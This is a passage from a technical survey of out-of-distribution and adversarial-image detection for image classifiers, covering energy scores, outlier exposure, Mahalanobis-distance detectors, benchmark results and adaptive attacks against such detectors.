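These equations define a density, but they don't make it match the distribution of the training data. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), which depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding any function of the image, c(x), to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, but it lowers the energy by c(x). For instance, adding 6 to each of the logits (6, −4, −4) moves that image's energy from about −6 to about −12. Two classifiers could therefore give the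 same probabilities for every image and still rank the images by energy in opposite orders.

Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of the training images. A gradient step raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own class's probability. These changes add up to zero, but the energy depends mostly on the largest logit, so it falls if the true class already has the largest logit. A density has to total 1, so raising it at the training images means lowering it elsewhere. Cross-entropy has no such constraint, because it is computed only on the training images.

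The level of the logits can be a poor guide in practice too. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests several scores for finding misclassified images, using new output layers trained on top of existing image networks. Averaged over four datasets, the AUROC was 0.876 for the top softmax probability and 0.784 for the energy. The paper attributes the energy's weaker result to output layers that leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

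Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier, JEM, to model the images as well as the labels. The log-likelihood of a labelled image is log p(y|x), the ordinary classification term, plus log p(x), which ordinary training leaves out. Raising log p(x) means lowering the energy of training images and raising the energy of images drawn from the model. To draw such an image, they start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to lower the energy, adding a little randomness at each step. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training.

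Published results suggest that an ordinary classifier's energy score works for some reason other than its resemblance to a density. If that resemblance were the reason, JEM's energy should make a better detector than an ordinary classifier's. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, JEM's density had an AUROC of 0.67 on SVHN, far above the 0.05 of a flow in the same comparison. But JEM's own softmax score reached 0.89, and Liu and colleagues got 0.91 from the energy of an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, JEM's density had an AUROC of 0.67, while JEM's softmax score and the ordinary classifier's energy both reached 0.87. This is not a clean test, because the networks differ and JEM's sampling is only approximate.

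One possible reason is that a classifier's features respond to patterns typical of the known classes. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, so it produces weaker features and smaller logits. The energy would then measure how much evidence the classifier finds for any known class, which is different from how common the image is. (Li and colleagues' 2025 critique of classifier-based detectors raises a related objection.)

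Grathwohl and colleagues also tried to detect points that have high density but lie outside the typical set. They reasoned that such a point should lie on a narrow peak, where the density changes quickly, so they scored images by the size of the gradient of log p(x) and treated a large gradient as a sign of an abnormal image. For JEM, this score worked much better than the density itself.

### Growing confidence far from the data

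Softmax and energy scores can also fail on inputs very far from the training data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions within which every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that moves away from the origin along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k has the form a_k·t + b_k, where t is the distance travelled. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

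For example, with two classes whose logits are 2t and t, the top probability rises from 73% at t = 1 to above 99.99% at t = 10. The energy falls from −2.3 to −20.0, so the distant input also looks more familiar by the energy score. The same happens along any line where the largest logit slope is positive.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't imply that every strange image gets high confidence. It also doesn't directly explain adversarial examples, which lie close to ordinary images. But it is a clear example of the failure described in the cause claim. Training does not constrain the logits in distant regions, and the network extends whatever linear function it has there.

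### Training on outliers

Training on examples of unfamiliar images can add some of the missing constraint. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this approach, called outlier exposure, in 2019. The classifier trains on its normal data as usual, and also learns to give every class the same probability when it is shown images from a second, unlabelled collection of outliers.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. They took a trained classifier and continued training it for ten epochs (passes through the data) with an extra penalty:

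L_energy = mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

Here x_in is a training image, x_out is an outlier, and m_in and m_out are chosen margins. If the margins are −20 and −5, a training image with energy −17 adds a penalty of 9 and an outlier with energy −7 adds a penalty of 4. Training images with energies below −20 and outliers with energies above −5 add no penalty. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, with all images that also appear in the CIFAR sets removed.

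The table gives their average FPR95 over six OOD test sets (lower is better).

| FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Energy | 33.0 | 73.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 | 58.1 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 | 47.6 |

Classification accuracy hardly changed. But the improvement from energy alone depends on the measure. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Its AUROC was lower than that of softmax on two of the test sets, SVHN and a set of textures. The test sets were also fairly easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10, because they showed digits, textures and scenes rather than animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excluded one of them, LSUN-Resize, from its benchmark because of obvious image artefacts.

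Outlier exposure works best when the training outliers resemble the ones that turn up later. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that suitable outliers are scarce in fields such as medical imaging. They instead train the classifier to give higher energy to altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or edge-filtered ones, than to the originals. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, create artificial outliers inside the network by mixing the features of images from different classes. They train an additional output to give these mixtures smaller features than those of real training images. They report results competitive with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, without real outliers.

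### Standing on a common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods on the same datasets and ensures that any outliers used in training share no classes with the test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets contain photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how hard existing detectors found them, so part of the gap in detection performance between the two groups results from the sorting.

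Several of the strongest newer methods change the activations in a late layer and then compute the energy from the resulting logits. ReAct caps unusually large activations. ASH sets most of the smaller activations to zero and can scale up the rest. SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the largest ones' share of the total. The SCALE figures below come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

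| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| SCALE | 84.8 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not run | not run |

Energy does better than softmax on far-OOD images, especially on ImageNet, but slightly worse on near-OOD ones. Activation shaping improves the ImageNet results considerably but makes the CIFAR-10 results worse. Even SCALE accepts 60% of near-OOD images on ImageNet when it is set to accept 95% of normal ones. Training the classifier better can help as much as using a better score. With AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, ASH reached 82.2% on near-OOD images and 96.1% on far-OOD ones.

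Outlier exposure had a clear lead on CIFAR-10. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, its lead over softmax shrank to 1.5 percentage points on near-OOD images, and it did slightly worse than softmax on far-OOD images (89.0% against 90.1%). Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find training outliers without overlap with the test sets.

The ImageNet figures above are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and activation shaping does not carry over well to other designs. Yahiaoui and colleagues list results for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ASH's AUROC was between 45% and 53% on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, about the same as guessing, while the top softmax probability's was between 74% and 86%. A plausible explanation is that ASH suits features that are never negative, such as ReLU outputs, whereas transformer features can be positive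 or negative.

### Attacked images that look more familiar than clean ones

Adversarial attacks can make these scores rank attacked images as more familiar than clean ones. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping the pixel's total change within a cap. With caps of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, the softmax score detected attacked images with AUROCs of 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02, and the energy score's AUROCs were within 0.004 of these. On the same networks, both scores had an AUROC of 0.89 at detecting images from SVHN and 0.85 at detecting images from CIFAR-100.

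An AUROC of 0.02 means a random attacked image looks more familiar than a random clean one about 98% of the time. The attack makes the classifier very confident in a wrong class, and under both scores, high confidence makes an image look familiar.

To see why the energy falls as well, it helps to separate two energies. The energy of the image, E(x), combines all the logits. The energy of the image with its label, E(x, y), is −f_y(x), the true class's logit with its sign reversed. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, use the fact that the cross-entropy loss is the difference between them:

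−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An untargeted attack, which counts any wrong answer as a success, is designed to make this difference as large as possible. It can raise E(x, y) by lowering the true class's logit and lower E(x) by raising a wrong one. Suppose the clean logits are (12, 2, 2) and the true class is the first. If the attack changes them to (2, 12, 2), the classifier is confidently wrong and the loss is about 10, but the energy of the image is still −12. If the attack continues to (2, 20, 2), the loss rises to 18 and the energy falls to −20. This drop in energy occurs only because the attack kept increasing the loss after the prediction was already wrong.

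This fits *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi, 2023), which found that untargeted PGD produced images with much lower energy than clean images, and that the energy kept falling with more steps.

In Mirza and colleagues' experiments, targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class t, in contrast raised the energy. The formula suggests that this happens because a targeted attack is designed to make E(x, t) − E(x) small, which it can do by suppressing every logit except the target's. For example, logits of (−2, 8, −2) would satisfy an attacker aiming for the second class, and their energy is −8, higher than the clean image's −12. The energy of an adversarial image therefore depends on what the attacker was optimising.

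Beadini and Masi describe untargeted adversarial images as very likely under the generative model hidden in the classifier, and contrast this with the common assumption that such images leave the data manifold. Their finding would contradict the location claim if the energy tracked the true density, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it does, so the finding does not show whether adversarial images are rare among natural ones. It does count against the detection claim for this score, because a detector that flags high energy would pass most of these images, and would pass them more readily as the attack got stronger.

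### Flagging unusually low energy

Since untargeted attacks push the energy down, Beadini and Masi proposed flagging images whose energy is too low. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8/255, this caught 98.4% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it caught 98.2% and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean ones. It caught 85.5% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with APGD, a variant of PGD. The method needs no training apart from choosing the threshold.

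They then designed an attack to defeat their own detector. High-Energy PGD maximises the loss plus λ·E(x + δ), with λ set to 1.2. Since the loss can be written as E(x, y) − E(x), the total is E(x, y) + 0.2·E(x), evaluated at the altered image. The E(x) term, which lowers the image's energy under ordinary PGD, now raises it slightly. On Imagenette, the energies of attacked and clean images then largely overlapped, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero, though a little more slowly than under ordinary PGD.

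If λ were 1, the objective would be just E(x, y). *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) had already shown that raising E(x, y) alone is enough to fool an ordinary classifier. Very low energy is therefore a side effect of attacking the cross-entropy loss, and an attacker can avoid it while giving up little. A detector that flagged both unfamiliar images with high energy and attacked images with low energy would have the same weakness, because High-Energy PGD is designed to keep energy in the normal range between the two thresholds.

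Low energy may also be a weaker signal for detecting attacks on classifiers that resist them. Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. When Mirza and colleagues compared leading robust classifiers, the more robust ones had smaller differences in energy between clean and attacked images.

Kalita and Singh tested a signal that does not depend on the level of confidence. Their detector makes six mild changes to an image, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and measures how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the confidence changes. Predictions on attacked images tend to be less stable. The detector's AUROC was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at the three attack sizes, compared with 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02 for softmax.

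Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack that rewards stable predictions, on four of the networks with perturbations capped at 4/255. With a moderate weight on stability, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. A heavy weight reduced the AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% for plain PGD. Evading this detector therefore reduced the attack's success rate much more than evading the energy detector did, though Kalita and Singh did not try stronger adaptive attacks.

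## The Mahalanobis detector: measuring distance from the training features

The energy score uses only a classifier's outputs, but the layer before them often holds more information. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, has 2,048 features in that layer but only 1,000 logits. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. They tested it on both unfamiliar and attacked images, which most earlier work had treated separately.

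### Distance in units of spread

Let f(x) be the vector of features for an input x. The detector first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c. It then computes a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

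The formula is easier to read when written in terms of the principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated. If y_i is the input's displacement from the class mean along component i, and λ_i is the variance of the training features along that component, the squared distance is the sum of y_i²/λ_i, so the detector measures each displacement in standard deviations.

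Suppose there are only two features, and the training features have a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. An input 5 units to the right of the class mean is one standard deviation away, so its score is 1. An input 0.5 units above the mean is five standard deviations away, so its score is 25. The second input counts as much more abnormal even though it is only a tenth as far from the mean.

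If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the score also measures density, because the log-density under the nearest class is a constant minus s(x)/2. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by its link to the softmax. Computing class probabilities from Gaussians with a shared covariance cancels the term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x), which is the same for every class, and leaves logits that are linear in the features, as in an ordinary output layer. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier can work well without Gaussian features. But assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax, which gave the assumption some support.

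The full detector has two additions. It changes each pixel of the image slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then rescores it, which in practice separates normal and unfamiliar images better. It also computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, using weights that a logistic regression learns from examples of normal and abnormal inputs. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 89.9% for the top softmax probability, 93.9% for the distance alone and 99.1% with both additions.

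### Tuning on the inputs to be detected

In their main OOD tests, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD set used for testing. A real user would rarely have such examples, so Lee and colleagues also tuned it on normal images and images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. Some results hardly changed, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the AUROC fell from 98.2% to 82.3% and the FPR95 rose from 9.1% to 43.4%.

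Tuning on a different OOD set from the one used for testing can be even worse. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the CIFAR-100 detector on SVHN and tested it on LSUN. Its AUROC was 43.4%, below chance.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector against FGSM and three stronger attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) search for very small changes that change the classifier's prediction. In one setting, they tuned the detector on examples of the attack being tested. In the other, they tuned it only on FGSM, so the other three attacks were unseen during tuning. The table shows the results for ResNets trained on three datasets.

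| AUROC (%) | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tuned on the same attack | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, tuned on FGSM | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100, tuned on the same attack | 99.8 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100, tuned on FGSM | 99.8 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| SVHN, tuned on the same attack | 99.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| SVHN, tuned on FGSM | 99.6 | 95.4 | 72.2 | 86.7 |

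After tuning on FGSM, the detector worked well on the closely related BIM attack but much less well on DeepFool. It was still more reliable than an older detector that combined feature density with softmax confidence. When the older detector was tuned on FGSM, its AUROC on BIM was 16.2% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, so it usually rated attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

Even in the unseen setting, the Mahalanobis detector had learned from examples of one attack. All four attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results are weak evidence that the detector would withstand an adaptive attack.

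### Rarely used directions

The Mahalanobis distance almost directly implements the unexplored-subspace view, because it gives the most weight to the directions in which the training features vary least. These directions correspond to the thin direction in Tanay and Griffin's picture of a sheet.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether those directions account for most of the detector's performance. They doubted the official explanation because a classifier's final features tend to spread out from the origin in a different direction for each class, so the classes should not share a covariance. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 512 final features, they separated the nine principal components with the most variance, which account for about 70% of the total, from the other 503.

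A new classifier trained on only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as one trained on all 512. One trained on the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate, where guessing gives 10%. But those 503 low-variance components were better than the first nine for detecting SVHN images, with an AUROC of 94.1% compared with 88.1%. Using all 512 gave 93.9%, and so did fitting one Gaussian to the whole training set without class information.

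The results on attacked images were similar. With CIFAR-10 and tuning on FGSM, the low-variance components and a single Gaussian gave an AUROC of 82.0% on DeepFool and 94.5% on CW, slightly better than the original detector in the same comparison. But with CIFAR-100 and tuning on DeepFool itself, they scored 73.5%, well below the original's 85.3%.

This supports a version of the location claim, because attacked images lie unusually far out in directions in which the training features vary little. The evidence that this location causes the misclassification is weaker. If those directions contribute little to classification, movement along them may be a by-product of the attack, and an attacker could perhaps avoid it without weakening the attack much. But Kamoi and Kobayashi trained new classifiers on the components and did not measure how much weight the original output layer gave them. That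 layer could be sensitive to low-variance directions without any effect on accuracy, as in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Repairs to the distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance works poorly on ImageNet. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 55.5% over four OOD sets for a ResNet-50. The distance reached 85.0% on textures but only 41.8% on Places, a set of scenes. A nearest-neighbour detector averaged 85.0%. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the closest training vectors, so it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

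Dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians also improves the Mahalanobis score. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the score can otherwise depend strongly on vector length, in which case unfamiliar images with short vectors pass as normal. The division weakens this dependence and makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better. The modified score beat nearest-neighbour and cosine-similarity scores in every case tested.

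*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the covariance estimate. It allows classes to have different covariances and reduces the influence of contaminated training examples. One of its estimators keeps only the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most tightly packed subset. The paper applies the resulting distances to adversarial examples, machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks.

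Choosing which layers to use is difficult. Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers than from the last one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in seven families of pretrained image models, using confidence scores instead of distances, and found that the last layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging scores from three to six well-chosen layers helped some models, especially CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, but the best combination changed with the normal dataset. The paper's method chooses layers without OOD examples, by looking for combinations that give normal images tightly concentrated scores. For one CLIP model with ImageNet as the normal data, it reduced the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, although on one of the four OOD sets the FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

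### Directions with little effect on the output

A direction can be unimportant to a classifier even if the training features vary a lot along it. The output layer computes the logits as Wa, where a is the feature vector and W is the weight matrix. For the ResNet-50 above, W turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so one more direction has no effect on the training loss.

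Zöngür and colleagues built a detector, ActSub, around such directions. The singular value decomposition splits W into perpendicular input directions and gives each one a number for how strongly it affects the logits. ActSub divides these directions into a "decisive" group and an "insignificant" group so that the two parts of a training image's feature vector have about the same length on average. For the insignificant part of an input's feature vector, it measures the cosine similarity to the most similar training images in a random tenth of the training set. For the decisive part, it applies an activation-shaping method such as SCALE and computes the energy. The final score combines the two scores by multiplication.

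They argue that training pushes the features of all images, including unfamiliar ones, towards the directions that distinguish the known classes. Training puts little of this pressure on the other directions, so they keep information about the input that the classifier didn't need. The results fit this argument for far-OOD images but not for near-OOD ones. The table shows the AUROC of the similarity score for an ImageNet ResNet-50 when the score is computed from different parts of the features, followed by the results for full detectors.

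| AUROC (%) | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, decisive part | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Similarity, all features | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Similarity, insignificant part | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The insignificant directions differ from the low-variance ones that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied. When Zöngür and colleagues used low-variance directions for the similarity score instead, the far-OOD AUROC fell from 92.7% to 71.6%. They also found that the direction that shifts all the logits equally was close to the highest-variance direction.

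Moving an image's features in a direction that leaves every logit the same cannot change the classifier's answer. Such movement can help reveal that an image is unfamiliar, but it cannot explain why an adversarial image fools the classifier.

### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind solves the basic problem. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but feature-based detectors measure how far its features are from the training features, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier's prediction is among the known classes. These measurements can give the wrong answer because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes.

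They demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, which classified 95% of test images correctly. This task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To see how common the problem is in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" for each OOD set, a linear classifier trained to separate normal features from OOD features using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. They treat the oracle's error on new examples as the lowest error any detector could achieve with those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, the error fell slowly with network size across the four networks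 tested. It was still above 5% for the largest, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

The Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant directions explained much of the gap. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the combined normal and OOD features, then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 components that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap for transformers.

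But the useful directions depended on the OOD set. For one transformer, keeping the 32 leading components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but clearly worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. So one cannot choose the right directions without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. Two methods that try to choose them from normal data alone, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, brought little or no improvement for transformers.

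They object to logit scores because uncertainty about the label is different from uncertainty about the source. An ImageNet photograph that shows several objects can have several correct labels, so a good classifier should be unsure about it even though it is in-distribution. When they compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about out-of-distribution inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks, and ImageNet classifiers were as confident about pictures of stripes as about normal images. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the top softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the FPR95 was about 95% on sentence pairs from a different source.

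They also examined several proposed remedies:

- Adding a feature score to a logit score helped on textures but brought no consistent gain elsewhere, and it cannot help when the features themselves overlap.
- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, although OOD inputs do not become any rarer.
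- An extra "none of these" class worked only for inputs like its training examples. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the extra one, a network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

A better density model doesn't solve the problem either, because the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Suppose in-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring points by the true in-distribution density flags values far from 0 on either side and gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far to the left rates larger values as more abnormal and gets a higher AUROC of 0.92.

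Li and colleagues found the same effect in the Mahalanobis detector. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance for a ResNet-50 with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. As they did this, the Gaussians fit the normal features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. So the extra weight on directions in which the features vary little, which helped Kamoi and Kobayashi detect house numbers, hurt detection here.

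### How far the critique reaches

The dog experiment shows that a detector can fail because the features lack the information it needs. The oracle is weaker evidence of a strict limit, because it is linear and uses only the last layer before the logits. A nonlinear detector, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, could do better with the same features, and earlier layers may preserve differences that the last layer discards. But the oracle consistently beat the best of six standard detectors in the experiments, so these possibilities do little to help existing methods.

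It is also hard to see what method would answer the right question. Estimating p(x|OOD) requires the same guess about where unfamiliar inputs come from as choosing a background density does. Li and colleagues accept much of this, since they find that density models and extra classes also fail. A score can still be useful if it usually matches the right answer. The benchmark results suggest that this is often true for far-OOD images and much less often for near-OOD ones.

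Which inputs a detector should flag also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to catch likely mistakes may want an ambiguous photograph flagged, even if it comes from the training distribution. By that standard, some of the errors that Li and colleagues count against logit scores are correct decisions.

Their point about overlapping features applies to adversarial images. If an attack gives an image the same features as an ordinary image of another class, no score computed from those features can flag it, however rare the image is in pixel space.

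### Why red ink is easier to detect than black

The detector's performance depends on the kind of OOD input even within a single dataset. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photographs with these artefacts. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. This is surprising because researchers usually assume that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data.

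The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Most of the 40 detectors showed the effect. When the artefact had a dissimilar colour, AUROC on the skin photographs fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for detectors based on the classifier's confidence. Only a diffusion-based reconstruction method showed no drop in any of the three skin-image tests.

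Anthony and colleagues tested whether colour was responsible. Recolouring the charts without changing their texture produced the same pattern. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and added small squares as artefacts. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but when they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect. The missed artefacts also matter in practice, since classification accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink.

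Their explanation follows from the formula for the distance. Changes in an artefact's colour tended to move the features along high-variance directions (the rank correlation between variance and sensitivity to colour was 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so even a large movement along these directions adds little to it, as with the step of 5 units in the two-feature example. The detector can therefore miss an input that is unusual in a high-variance direction.

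Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to choose the five components most sensitive to colour. Removing these components narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, and the improvement carried over to ink marks. But choosing them required labelled artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours, so this fix also depends on knowing something in advance about the inputs to be detected.

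## Density detectors tested on adversarial images

In 2016 and 2017, before the Mahalanobis detector, three groups built detectors specifically for attacks, assuming that adversarial images are abnormal under the training distribution. One measured density in a classifier's features, another examined rarely used directions in pixel space, and the third compared whole sets of images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested all three with a stronger attack and found that adversarial photographs often did not look rare.

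### Counting neighbours among the features

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. They reasoned that an adversarial change must move an image off the manifold because it does not alter the image's meaning. This does not strictly follow, since slanting a handwritten 4 also preserves its meaning but keeps it on the manifold.

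They estimated density in the last hidden layer, where they expected the manifold of each class to have a simpler shape than in pixel space. If φ(x) is the feature vector of an image x, and the classifier assigns x to class t, the kernel density estimate is

K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖²/σ²)

The sum runs over the training images x_i of class t. A training image adds nearly 1 if its features are close to those of x and nearly 0 if they are far away, so K(x) is a soft count of neighbours. The detector flags images with a low count.

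The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. At a distance of 2, a training image adds 0.02 to the count if σ is 1 and 0.78 if σ is 4. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimate has a spike at every training image and gaps in between, so normal test images look rare. If it is too large, the estimate is so smooth that almost nothing looks rare.

Feinman and colleagues added a second measure based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. They ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off and measured how much the predictions varied. A logistic regression, trained on examples of the attacks, combined the two measures. Its AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The normal examples included images with random changes of the same size as the attacks, so detecting that an image had changed was not enough to identify an attack.

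The density measure alone also passed this check. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a lower density than its original in 70% of cases for FGSM and 92% for a version of the CW attack that alters few pixels. It had a lower density than a randomly altered copy of the original in 70% and 90% of cases, respectively.

### Rarely used directions in pixel space

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) applied much the same idea to raw pixels that the Mahalanobis detector later applied to features. Like that detector, their method expressed an image's coordinates along the principal components in standard deviations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, and they kept only the coordinates from about the 2,500th onwards, where the training images vary least. They flagged the image if these coordinates had an unusually large variance.

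The AUROC for FGSM images was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For an attack that takes many small steps, it was 100%, 92.8% and 92.4%, respectively. On MNIST, the score of every FGSM image was more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean images. A gap that large suggests that MNIST has a peculiarity, which Carlini and Wagner later found.

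### Comparing whole sets of images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the one the classifier learned, because otherwise the classifier would get them right. They looked for the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a set of clean images x and a set of suspect images y, its square is

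MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

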